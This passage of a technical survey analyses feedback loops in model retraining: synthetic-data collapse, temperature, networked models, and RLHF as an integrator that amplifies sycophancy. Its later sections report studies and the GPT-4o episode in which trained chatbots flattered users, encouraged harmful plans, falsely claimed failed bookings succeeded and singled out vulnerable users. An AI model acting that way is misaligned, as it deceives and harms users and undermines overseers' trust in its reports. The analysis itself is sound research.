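Adding fresh real data to the pool corrects such faults very slowly if the developer keeps all the earlier data. Hardt shows that if each round then adds r units of real data and g units of synthetic data, the error shrinks in proportion to t^(−r/(r+g)), where t is the number of rounds. With one real unit for every nine synthetic ones, this is t^(−0.1). If the developer instead trains on only the latest ten units, the error falls by 10% each round. The table assumes an initial pool of ten units.

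| Rounds | Remaining error, old data replaced | Remaining error, everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 52% |

Replacement halves the first model's error in about seven rounds, while accumulation takes about 1,500. Accumulation is slower because the accumulated pool already matches the current model, so each unit of real data must outweigh a growing amount of old data.

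The table leaves out sampling noise, which accumulation handles better than replacement. With 10 real and 90 synthetic samples per round, replacement gives the mean a typical error of about 0.23 standard deviations, however long the loop runs. Accumulation that starts from 100 representative real samples keeps this error below about 0.13. Accumulation is therefore better when the original data are good and noise is the main concern, while replacement with some fresh data is better when the original data are wrong or out of date.

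Neither remedy fully removes an error that repeats in every generation. If every fit adds the same error d, replacement without real data gives an error of 100d after 100 generations. Accumulation reduces this to d·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 5.2d, but the sum grows without limit with more generations. This may be why the StyleGAN2 faces still deteriorated when the training set contained all the original photographs and a growing pool of synthetic images.

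A developer that can tell real data from synthetic data can do better than either option by keeping all the real data that arrive but only the newest synthetic data. If it keeps the newest nine synthetic units, the synthetic fraction is 9/10 in the first round, 9/11 in the second and 9/12 in the third. After ten rounds only about 1% of the first model's error remains, and the old real data also help to average out sampling noise.

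### Sampling temperature and calibration

The results so far mostly assume that a model's output follows the distribution it has learned. In practice, developers adjust a setting called temperature, T, which replaces each output's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 make likely outputs even likelier, and temperatures above 1 bring the probabilities closer together.

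*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling at any temperature other than 1 eventually destroys the information in the original data. The loop keeps all past data and adds the model's own output each round. At low temperatures, the model most likely ends up producing only a few outputs, and in the ideal limit just one. At high temperatures, some outputs may disappear and the rest become almost equally likely. The theorems assume that the model can fit its training data closely, and they still apply if a limited amount of outside data enters each round.

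Suppose a model has learned to use one of two phrasings 60% of the time. At T = 0.8, it uses that phrasing 62.4% of the time. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, the logarithm of the odds grows by a factor of 1/T = 1.25 per round, so the gain is above 1, and the phrasing's share reaches 98% after ten rounds. At T = 1.25, the factor is 0.8, so the loop is stable by the small-gain test. The share therefore moves towards 50%, which erases the original preference.

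Accumulating data slows this process but does not stop it. At T = 0.8, a small imbalance between the two phrasings grows with the fourth root of the pool's size, so it doubles each time the pool grows 16-fold. At T = 1, Marchi and colleagues find that random errors stay bounded, which agrees with the bell-curve calculation. They compare the loop at this temperature to a marginally stable system, which a persistent disturbance can destabilise, however small it is.

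Fresh real data can bring the gain back below 1. If the model chooses between two phrasings, samples at a temperature T below 1, and is retrained on new data that replace the old, the loop gain is at most λ/T, where λ is the synthetic fraction of the data. At T = 0.8, the loop is therefore stable if more than 20% of the data are real, but it settles at a distorted distribution. For example, if the first phrasing makes up 60% of the real data, its share settles at 63% when half the training data are synthetic and at 74% when three quarters are.

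Several common practices resemble lowering the temperature. When Alemohammad and colleagues sampled closer to the typical image, quality held up better but diversity fell faster. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so some of the decline in their experiment may come from biased generation rather than the sampling noise that their theory describes.

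Biased generation can also amplify social biases. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), whom Hardt cites on this risk, link the extent of amplification to calibration, meaning that a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. For example, a model might label pictures of cooks whose faces are hidden, where 60% of the real labels are "woman". If the model always gives the more likely answer, it writes "woman" every time. If half of the next training set consists of such labels, the share rises to 80% and stays there. A model that instead writes "woman" for a random 60% of the pictures makes more mistakes on individual pictures but keeps the overall share at 60%.

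### Networks of models

Developers also train their models on the output of other developers' models. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give the example of Orca, a language model fine-tuned on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They represent the models as a graph, with an arrow from model j to model i if i trains on the output of j.

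Each model has a local amplification factor, which describes how strongly retraining enlarges a disturbance that arrives in its synthetic data:

β = w·M / (α + w·(α − L·ε))

The symbols w, α and L have the same meanings as in Bertrand and colleagues' condition. The distance ε now runs from the model's real data to the source output furthest from that data. M measures how strongly a change in a source model affects the receiving model's training gradient. For a one-parameter model that fits its data perfectly and trains on its own output, M equals α and ε is zero, so β = w/(1 + w), which is the synthetic fraction λ.

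Wei and colleagues multiply each model's factor by the share of its synthetic data that comes from each source and arrange the results in a matrix. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1 and every α exceeds L·ε, the network returns to its fixed point after small disturbances. Mahrous and Di Pietro used the same kind of test for several learners sharing a population. The theorem assumes that a fixed point exists and that data are unlimited, so it does not cover sampling noise.

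Take two models with factors 1.5 and 0.5 that train only on each other's output and their own real data. The matrix is

| | From model 1 | From model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To model 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| To model 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The network's spectral radius is √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 0.87, which is below 1, so the network is stable. A disturbance of size 1 in model 2 becomes at most 1.5 in model 1 after one round and at most 0.75 back in model 2 after the next, so it loses at least a quarter of its size on every full trip. The product of the two factors, 0.75, is the loop gain in the small-gain theorem. The network fails a cruder test in the paper, which uses only the largest factor and the overall strength of the connections, because 1.5 exceeds 1.

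If each model instead takes half of its synthetic data from itself and half from the other, with the same factors, the spectral radius rises to exactly 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The radius rises because more of model 1's output now returns to model 1, where the amplification is strongest.

Wei and colleagues also define the gain of a cycle in the graph as the geometric mean of its steps' factors. The spectral radius is at least as large as the highest cycle gain, so one strongly amplifying cycle is enough to make a network fail the test. But checking each cycle separately is not enough. In the half-and-half network, the two models' own loops have gains of 0.75 and 0.25 and the cycle between them has a gain of 0.43, yet the spectral radius is 1.

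For large neural networks, the factors themselves may be far too pessimistic, because the formula combines the strongest sensitivity in any direction with the weakest curvature in any direction. Suppose a single perfect model has a curvature of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, and trains on equal amounts of real data and its own output. Its true loop gain is 0.5 in every direction, but the formula gives β = 5. Rescaling the parameters removes the discrepancy here, as reweighting the errors fixed the problem in the earlier two-video example.

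A stable network can still become uniform. Suppose two perfectly fitted models start from different real datasets, and half of each model's training data is the other model's output. At the fixed point, the difference between their average outputs is a third of the difference between their datasets' averages. Wei and colleagues measure diversity as a variance, so the models' diversity is a ninth of that in the real data. In general, their bound on diversity falls as the models use more of one another's output and as the network becomes better connected.

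### Tests on CIFAR-10

To test the theory, Wei and colleagues retrained four image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Two were diffusion models and two used a related method called flow matching. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and then trained on a mixture of 10,000 real and synthetic images. The researchers compared four graphs, including one in which each model trained only on its own output and real data.

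A higher synthetic fraction reduced image quality in every graph. Two graphs with the same overall connection strength gave different results, as did two with the same arrows but different weights, so neither property alone determined the outcome. Shorter cycles seemed to reduce the damage on CIFAR-10, but in separate tests on artificial data they sometimes made it worse. When the models started from different classes of pictures, denser connections and more synthetic data generally made their outputs more alike. The isolated models were an exception, because their outputs differed partly due to their own errors.

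These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they do not show whether its threshold is correct. The main paper reports no spectral radius for the CIFAR-10 networks, so readers cannot tell whether quality held up when the radius was below 1 and collapsed when it was above 1. Some loss of quality is also expected when the loop is stable, because training errors still accumulate to a finite level.

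*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) proposes a different threshold, borrowed from the study of infectious disease. Contaminated models infect collections of data, which infect further models, while filtering and retraining cure them. The reproduction number is a geometric mean over the two infection steps, much like a cycle gain. Wang estimates it at between 1.1 and 6.6 using assumed rates, and calls the calibration illustrative. A reproduction number above 1 would mean only that contamination persists. Whether models then deteriorate depends on the fraction of synthetic data, the errors in each fit and how the models generate output.

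The same paper reports small experiments with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. When all the data were synthetic, perplexity was about 2 points better if the data came from several models instead of one, though the statistical evidence was weak. The benefit disappeared when half the data were real.

### Evidence from frontier models

None of these papers reports checking its condition on the training data of a frontier model. The experiments used small language models and image generators. The closest evidence concerns LAION-5B, a public image collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from at least four earlier image generators in it, which shows that the loop is closed but does not give the value of λ.

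Public documents contain little information about how much of a model's training data is machine-written. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) lists the training data of prominent language models, but its main table covers only models whose data sources are explicitly stated. Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written can't be used instead, because developers filter what they collect and also add synthetic data on purpose.

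The synthetic fraction is the easiest quantity in these conditions for a developer to check. The developer can count the synthetic data it generates and look up its temperature settings. For text from the web, it would have to separate machine-written pages from human ones, which Fu and colleagues describe as difficult to do reliably, and it would not know the temperature settings other developers used to generate the machine-written pages. The curvature and sensitivity constants in the network test are even harder to obtain because they describe the model near a fixed point that it may never have reached.

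## Can repeated training on human feedback be bounded?

In the model-collapse loops, a model's output mostly entered the next training set without anyone judging it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers the raters would score highly. A systematic error in the raters' judgement can therefore enter the loop again in every round.

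Each round begins with the current policy, which is the model treated as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The policy answers a set of prompts, and people say which of two answers they prefer. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry rule, under which people should prefer an answer that scores g points more than another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). The developer then optimises the policy to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. After deployment, people rate the new policy's answers and the next round begins.

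### The penalty weight as a gain limit

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability of answer y and r(y) its score. The developer maximises

E[r(y)] − τ·KL(π, π_ref)

where τ is the penalty weight (many papers write β). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π gives, and its unit is the nat. Now define

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

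where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result turns the objective into

τ·log Z − τ·KL(π, π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result to replace reinforcement learning with weighted supervised training.

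For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

log(π*(a)/π*(b)) = log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/τ

Each extra point of score difference between two answers raises their log-odds by 1/τ, where τ is the penalty weight, so halving τ doubles the response. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that, for any number of possible answers, the probabilities change by at most 1/(2τ) times the change in the scores, with both changes measured in the same norm. The reference policy doesn't affect this limit, because it only adds a fixed amount to each answer's softmax input.

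The penalty also limits how far the policy can move. Since π* does at least as well on the objective as the reference policy, its KL divergence from the reference is at most the increase in average score divided by τ.

### Fixed and moving references

Developers differ in what they use as the reference in later rounds. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports that in alignment practice the reference is almost always the initial fine-tuned model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes iterative direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In this method, each round's policy typically becomes the reference for the next.

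The following comparison of the two designs is derived from the formula for π*, assuming exact optimisation, and is not an experimental finding. Suppose 20% of the original policy's answers to some prompt are flattering, and raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. With τ = 0.5, each round adds 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to the reference policy's log-odds of flattery.

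| Rounds | Flattering answers, fixed reference | Flattering answers, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 27% | 45% |
| 5 | 27% | 65% |
| 10 | 27% | 93% |
| 20 | 27% | 99.9% |

With a fixed reference, every round starts from the same odds, so the shift never exceeds 0.4, but with a moving reference the shifts add up. Shu and colleagues prove that K exact rounds with the same scores produce the same policy as a single round with penalty weight τ/K.

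Repeated training on human feedback acts as an integrator, a block whose output is the running sum of its inputs. Here the output is the log-odds of a type of response. An integrator has no finite gain, because any constant nonzero input, however small, eventually pushes the output past every limit. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but their incremental gain (the difference between two outputs relative to the difference between their inputs) is also unbounded. If raters on one platform lean very slightly towards flattery and raters on another lean very slightly against it, the share of flattering responses eventually approaches 100% on the first platform and 0% on the second.

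Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove a similar contrast for a simpler loop. In each round, people choose among K answers from the current model, and the next model trains on their choices. Without other data, a change in the scores can move the final distribution as far as two distributions can be apart, and Zhao and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change can be enough. Now let a share α of each training set come from a fixed reference source. If ρ = (1 − α)·K is below 1, changing every score by at most η moves the distribution by at most

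η·ρ / (4(1 − ρ))

in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers. With two answers to choose from and 75% reference data, ρ is 0.5 and the limit is η/4, however many rounds follow. This condition is demanding, since more than half the data must come from the reference source even when K = 2. Whether the loop converges with less is an open question for finite K.

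A design between the two extremes also has a finite gain. Suppose each new reference averages the log-probabilities of the latest policy, weighted 80%, and the original policy, weighted 20%. The total shift in log-odds then settles at five times the shift from a single round. In the flattery example, the total shift levels off at 2.0 and the share of flattering answers at 65%.

### Raters who change

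So far the raters' preferences have been constant, which leaves out the model's effect on them. Suppose that exposure changes these preferences, so that the score difference is 0.2 + c·p, where p is the current share of flattering answers. If c is positive, people like flattery more as they see more of it. With a fixed reference, the loop gain is at most c/(4τ), because the slope of p as a function of the log-odds never exceeds 1/4.

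With τ = 0.5 and c = 1, the loop gain is at most 0.5, and the share of flattering answers settles at 51%, instead of the 27% it would reach with constant raters. With c = 3, the small-gain test fails and the share climbs to 99%, even though the reference is fixed. A fixed reference therefore gives the policy a finite gain, but the whole loop passes the test only if τ is large enough relative to the raters' sensitivity.

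If c is negative, raters tire of flattery as it spreads. With a moving reference, the loop then has integral action, and it can settle only where raters are indifferent between the two kinds of answer or where one kind has vanished. With c = −0.5, the share of flattering answers settles at 40%, even from a starting share of 5%. This is a good outcome if the raters' indifference reflects good judgement, but the limit depends entirely on them, because the original policy's tendency towards candour has no lasting effect.

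### Four rounds of simulated RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the loop over several rounds for overoptimisation, in which a policy's scores from the reward model keep rising while its real quality falls. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and also measured real quality.

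In each of four rounds, the large model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised the policy for 6,000 steps. They varied which comparisons each reward model learned from, how they combined reward models from different rounds, and which policy each round started from. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

Overoptimisation became milder over the rounds but remained under every method. In the first round, the policy's real score fell below zero once it had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at such distances. Most methods improved little after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that keeping old data lowers the learner's gain,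 but the larger training set could also explain it, since more data makes a reward model more accurate even in a single round.

Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy in every round was the most robust choice. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average real score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. A version that sampled comparisons the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every time. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

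The integrator argument predicts this ranking, but the ranking is weak evidence for the mechanism. The starting policy also served as the reference for the penalty, so the two changed together. The penalty weight was only 0.0001, which makes the theoretical gain limit 1/(2τ) equal to 5,000. If a policy raised its average score by one point, the formula would allow it to move 10,000 nats, or 50 times the distance at which the first round went wrong. Something other than the penalty must have kept the policies closer to their references, most likely the limited number of optimisation steps. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of the continued runs partly to a loss of randomness in the policy's answers, which left later training little variety to learn from.

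Training with a fixed reference can also fail in practice if the penalty is too small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the KL divergence from a frozen reference keeps growing and scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends a penalty weight of at least 0.001. At that minimum, a one-point increase in reward still allows a divergence of up to 1,000 nats.

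Wolf and colleagues also relate their loop to performative prediction. The reward model corresponds to the deployed model, because the policy trained on it determines which answers the next reward model learns from. They conclude that the 2020 convergence theorem does not apply, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimised policy, so the distribution map is generally not ε-sensitive. An exactly optimised policy with a penalty has a finite sensitivity to the scores, but that sensitivity is 5,000, which is too large to be of practical use.

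The simulated rater never changed its preferences, so c was zero. The policy could affect the reward model only by changing which answers were compared. If a reward model had matched the rater on every possible answer, retraining would have left it unchanged whatever the policy did. The experiment therefore supports the claim that repeated rounds can correct a reward model's errors when the raters' judgement is reliable and constant. It provides no evidence about raters whose preferences change or who make the same error in every round.

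### When moving the reference helps

A finite gain doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts and periodically reset the reference to the current policy. In theory, i resets with the same reward model are equivalent to dividing the penalty weight by i, which agrees with Shu and colleagues' theorem. In practice, the resets did better than a fixed reference for three of the four models. Summaries from the smallest Pythia model, which has a billion parameters, beat the human-written ones 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without. No fixed penalty weight the researchers tried matched the result with resets.

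Their explanation is that long training between resets leads to flatter regions, where small policy changes alter the score less and the reward model is more accurate. On a second task of following general instructions, resets helped slightly for one model size and hurt for the other two. The experiment used one reward model and no new human feedback, so the resets could not accumulate a bias over successive rounds of rating. It does show that exact optimisation, which the integrator argument assumes, can be a poor description of real training.

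### The direction of drift

A gain limit says how far a policy can move but not whether it moves towards better answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the direction from the same formula for π*. Let A(y) be 1 if an answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed and 0 if it does not. Averaging A under π* and under the reference policy gives

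change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/τ)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the reference policy's answers. Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing answers have larger exponential weights, exp(r/τ), on average than the others. If optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of the others) / τ

where p is the original rate of agreement. In the flattery example, this gives 0.16 × 0.2/0.5, or 6.4 percentage points, close to the exact 7.2. The factor p(1 − p) also means that a policy which almost never agrees with false beliefs changes little in one round, even if the reward model favours agreement.

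Shapira and colleagues point out that strong optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives heavy weight to rare, very high-scoring answers. Suppose that every candid answer scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0.9 and the remaining 1% score 3, so the agreeing answers have a lower average, 0.92. If 20% of the original answers agree, one round with τ = 2 lowers that share to 19.5%. With a moving reference, the share is still 19.5% after two rounds, and a developer who stopped testing there would conclude that the training reduced sycophancy. It then rises to 25% after four rounds, 54% after six and 88% after eight.

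The bias toward agreeing answers comes from the raters. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model that can represent their preferences exactly gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones if and only if the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as with a thumbs-up button, because people who hold a false belief may favour answers that agree with it.

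To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers from an ordinary model, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure doesn't translate directly into a rate of sycophancy, because one of the two kinds of answer might be rare when a model isn't instructed to write it.

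Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of each agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = max(0, τ·log(m₁/m₀))

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/τ) over the reference policy's agreeing and other answers. In the flattery example λ is 0.2, which cancels the raters' bias exactly. Among all policies that do not agree more often than the reference policy, the corrected one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result, so it gives up as little as possible of what the training achieved.

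The remedy depends on reliably detecting agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Their analysis covers one round, but over many rounds with a moving reference, the bias left by an imperfect correction would accumulate. If the penalty removed 90% of the 0.2-point bias in every round, flattery would still reach 93%, though it would take 100 rounds instead of ten.

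### Users who reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model from Meta, and each round used ratings of the latest version's conversations. Some users wanted encouragement for drug use or violence. Others asked the chatbot to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed.

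Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful plans and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The behaviour became more extreme as training continued. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In another test, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved properly with everyone else. The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, so ratings from the other 98% need not offset those from the 2% when the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. A bound on the average change in behaviour could fail to detect this, because the average rate of harmful answers would rise by at most two percentage points even if every vulnerable user received one. A useful certificate would have to limit the change for the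 worst-affected group.

Adding outside data stabilised several earlier loops but helped little here. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round, up to 75% of the total, without much reducing the harmful behaviour. The safety data didn't cover the kinds of conversation in which the chatbot's behaviour was drifting, so it had little effect there, though it did make the model look better on safety benchmarks. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

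The simulated users rated in fixed ways and were vulnerable by design. The study shows that repeated training can quickly teach a model to find and exploit such ratings, but it doesn't show how often real users give them. Williams and colleagues cite companies that had retrained deployed chatbots on user feedback by 2024.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used chatbot. OpenAI said that the update's changes, including a new signal from user ratings, together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

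This can happen even if the penalty weight τ is not reduced, as a weighted sum of two scores shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer one point below an honest one, while user ratings score it two points above. If user ratings have a weight of 10%, the sycophantic answer is 0.7 points behind. At 40% it is 0.2 points ahead, so optimisation favours sycophancy. OpenAI has not published the weights it gives its reward signals.

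OpenAI's own monitoring formed a second feedback loop, which worked within days. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt the night before it began the rollback. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user tests. Its deployment checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

The episode confirms one pass through the loop, in which users' ratings changed a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. OpenAI rolled back the update before it could train another model on reactions to it, so the episode doesn't show that the loop was unstable. A model can change a lot in one step even when the loop gain is well below 1. In the fixed-reference example, the share of flattering answers rose from 20% to 27% and then stayed there. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it didn't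 specify in its account which policy served as the reference for each, so we can't tell whether biases could have accumulated from one update to the next.

It also doesn't show how users' ratings would have changed with longer exposure. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. User tests had been favourable, but the reaction after release helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the model. People might have tired of the flattery, which would make c negative, or the wider public might have differed from the test group. Separating these explanations would require ratings from the same people over a longer period.

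## Could the loop gain of a real system be measured?

To certify its retraining loop, an operator would first have to choose an output to bound, such as average watch time or each student's chance of graduating, and a norm for changes in that output. It would then need upper bounds on the learner's gain and the population's gain. The bound on the population's gain must hold for every model the operator might deploy, including models not yet trained.

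The learner's gain is easier to bound because the learner is the operator's own software. With squared loss and a ridge penalty δ, for example, the gain is 1/(1 + δ). A neural network has no such formula, but the operator can refit it on slightly altered copies of the training data and compare the results without deploying anything. The population's gain is harder to bound because it depends on how people react to models they have not yet encountered.

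### Three successive models

Retraining changes the deployed model anyway, and Hardt shows that under his assumptions three successive models reveal how strongly people respond. In the watch-time loop, where h(t+1) = s + k·h(t), subtracting one round from the next gives

h(t+2) − h(t+1) = k·(h(t+1) − h(t))

The feedback coefficient k is therefore the ratio of two successive changes in the prediction. Suppose s = 1 and k = 0.6, but the developer knows neither value. If the first prediction is 0, the next two are 1 and 1.6. The prediction changes by 1 and then by 0.6, so k = 0.6/1 = 0.6. The first refit then gives s = 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 1, and the fixed point is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The developer could deploy 2.5 immediately, while ordinary retraining would need about seven more rounds to come within 1% of it.

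The method works even if the loop doesn't converge. With k = 1.5, the predictions are 0, 1 and 2.5, and the ratio of successive changes is 1.5. With a ridge penalty, the ratio becomes k/(1 + δ), so a developer can measure a strong response while the penalty keeps the loop stable.

However, the calculation assumes that every refit finds the exact average outcome and that s and k stay constant. Small departures from these assumptions can change the answer considerably.

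| Situation | Predictions | Measured ratio | True k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact refits, constant signal | 0, 1, 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| First refit 0.05 too high, second 0.05 too low | 0, 1.05, 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Signal rises from 1 to 1.2 | 0, 1, 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| Signal falls from 1 to 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.7 | 0.70 | 1.2 |

The last row is the most dangerous because an unstable loop appears to pass the test. If the signal instead rises by the same amount every round, the ratio approaches 1 in any stable loop, whatever the value of k.

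Noise distorts the measurement more as the loop settles, because the true changes shrink. In the example with k = 0.6, the true change per round is 0.006 after ten rounds, far smaller than an error of 0.05. Pooling many videos doesn't solve this, because a refit that comes out too high by chance tends to be followed by a fall. If the errors are independent, the pooled ratio in a settled loop approaches −(1 − k)/2. For k = 0.6 this is −0.2, so the operator would conclude that its predictions are slightly self-defeating when they are actually self-reinforcing.

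Pooling also hides differences between users. Suppose k is 0.3 for one video's audience and 1.1 for another's, and both videos have a signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0. Hardt's pooled formula gives 0.7 after two refits, although the second video's predictions will diverge. After a third refit it gives 1.04, because the diverging video now accounts for most of the movement. A separate ratio for each video avoids the problem unless the prediction for one video affects the watch time of another. If it does, the developer needs about as many independent changes as there are interacting predictions. With 100 interacting videos and 36 deployments a year, this would take almost three years.

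### Logged data and randomised exposure

A platform also logs every view, but logs from a settled loop cannot separate preference from influence. Suppose the platform predicts 50 seconds for video A and 75 for video B, and people watch for exactly those times on average. The log would fit perfectly if k were 0 and viewers simply preferred B, but it would fit just as well if k were 0.8, the stable signals were only 10 and 15 seconds, and prominence accounted for the rest.

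The platform could estimate k by adding 10 seconds to a video's ranking score for a random group of viewers. Average watch time in that group would not change if k is 0, and would rise by 8 seconds if k is 0.8. If individual watch times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 12,000 independent views in each group are enough to estimate k to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A large platform could collect these within a day.

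A short experiment can miss habits, which take time to form. To capture them, a platform can keep a randomly chosen holdout group on an old model, or on an unpersonalised ranking, for months. The difference between this group and other users then includes the slower responses. As with the A/B tests discussed earlier, this difference doesn't include the effect of retraining if one model learns from everyone's data.

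To include retraining, the platform could split its users at random into two halves and give each half its own model, trained only on that half's data. Suppose the two models' predictions start at 0 and 1, k is 0.6, and the signal rises from 1 to 1.2 after the first refit. The first model's predictions are 0, 1 and 1.8, and the second's are 1, 1.6 and 2.16. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36. Each gap is still k times the previous one because the drift affects both halves equally. This design directly tests whether the starting model's influence dies out, but each model has only half the data, and users in different halves must not influence one another.

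### Clicks on search results

Researchers can also randomise exposure without a platform's help. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranged Google and Bing results for 85 participants over five months. For each query, the extension chose at random between the original page and altered versions, which swapped results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. It made the changes in about 40 milliseconds, before the page became visible. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days, in case people behaved differently at the start, and analysed 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

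Moving Google's first result down one position lowered its click rate from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two positions lowered the rate by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, which accounted for 3.2% of clicks, a one-position drop combined with the advertisements and boxes removed 66% of the first result's clicks.

In every order tested, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A system that ranked results by raw clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with. There was also evidence that clicks depended partly on the result itself, because Google's original first result attracted more clicks in the top position than other results did when moved there.

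These are effects per position, whereas a gain is an effect per unit of change in the model. Suppose a search engine ranks results by predicted click rate and its top two predictions differ by 5 percentage points. Raising the second prediction by slightly more than 5 points swaps the results and lowers the former leader's click rate by about 19 points, a ratio of nearly 4. As with the cutoff in the schools example, the incremental gain for a single query has no finite bound.

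A certificate needs an upper bound on the search engine's influence, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, because some untested arrangement might move more clicks. Their analysis also assumes that altering a page does not affect how people respond to later queries, which excludes gradual changes in habits or trust. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-position drop in the UK.

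### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated middle-school students' chances of graduating on time. It labelled a student high-risk if the estimate, plus a margin of about 0.03, fell below 0.785. Students just above and just below such a cutoff should be nearly identical apart from the label, so comparing them reveals the label's effect. This method is called regression discontinuity.

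In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues applied it to 1,888 students within 0.01 of the cutoff. They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Because the interval includes zero, the study does not establish that outcomes jump at the cutoff, although Farina and Perdomo cite it as showing that they do.

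If the jump is real, the incremental gain for an individual student has no finite bound either. But the same jump implies a small gain for the state's average graduation rate. Raising every score by 0.01 (one point) would move about half of the 1,888 students across the cutoff. The study had scores and outcomes for about 215,000 students, but its regression covered only districts that used the system. Even if those districts had just half the students and the true effect were 11.6 points, the one-point rise would lower the average graduation rate by about 0.1 points. The gain through this cutoff would be about 0.1, so the jump would not prevent a certificate for the average.

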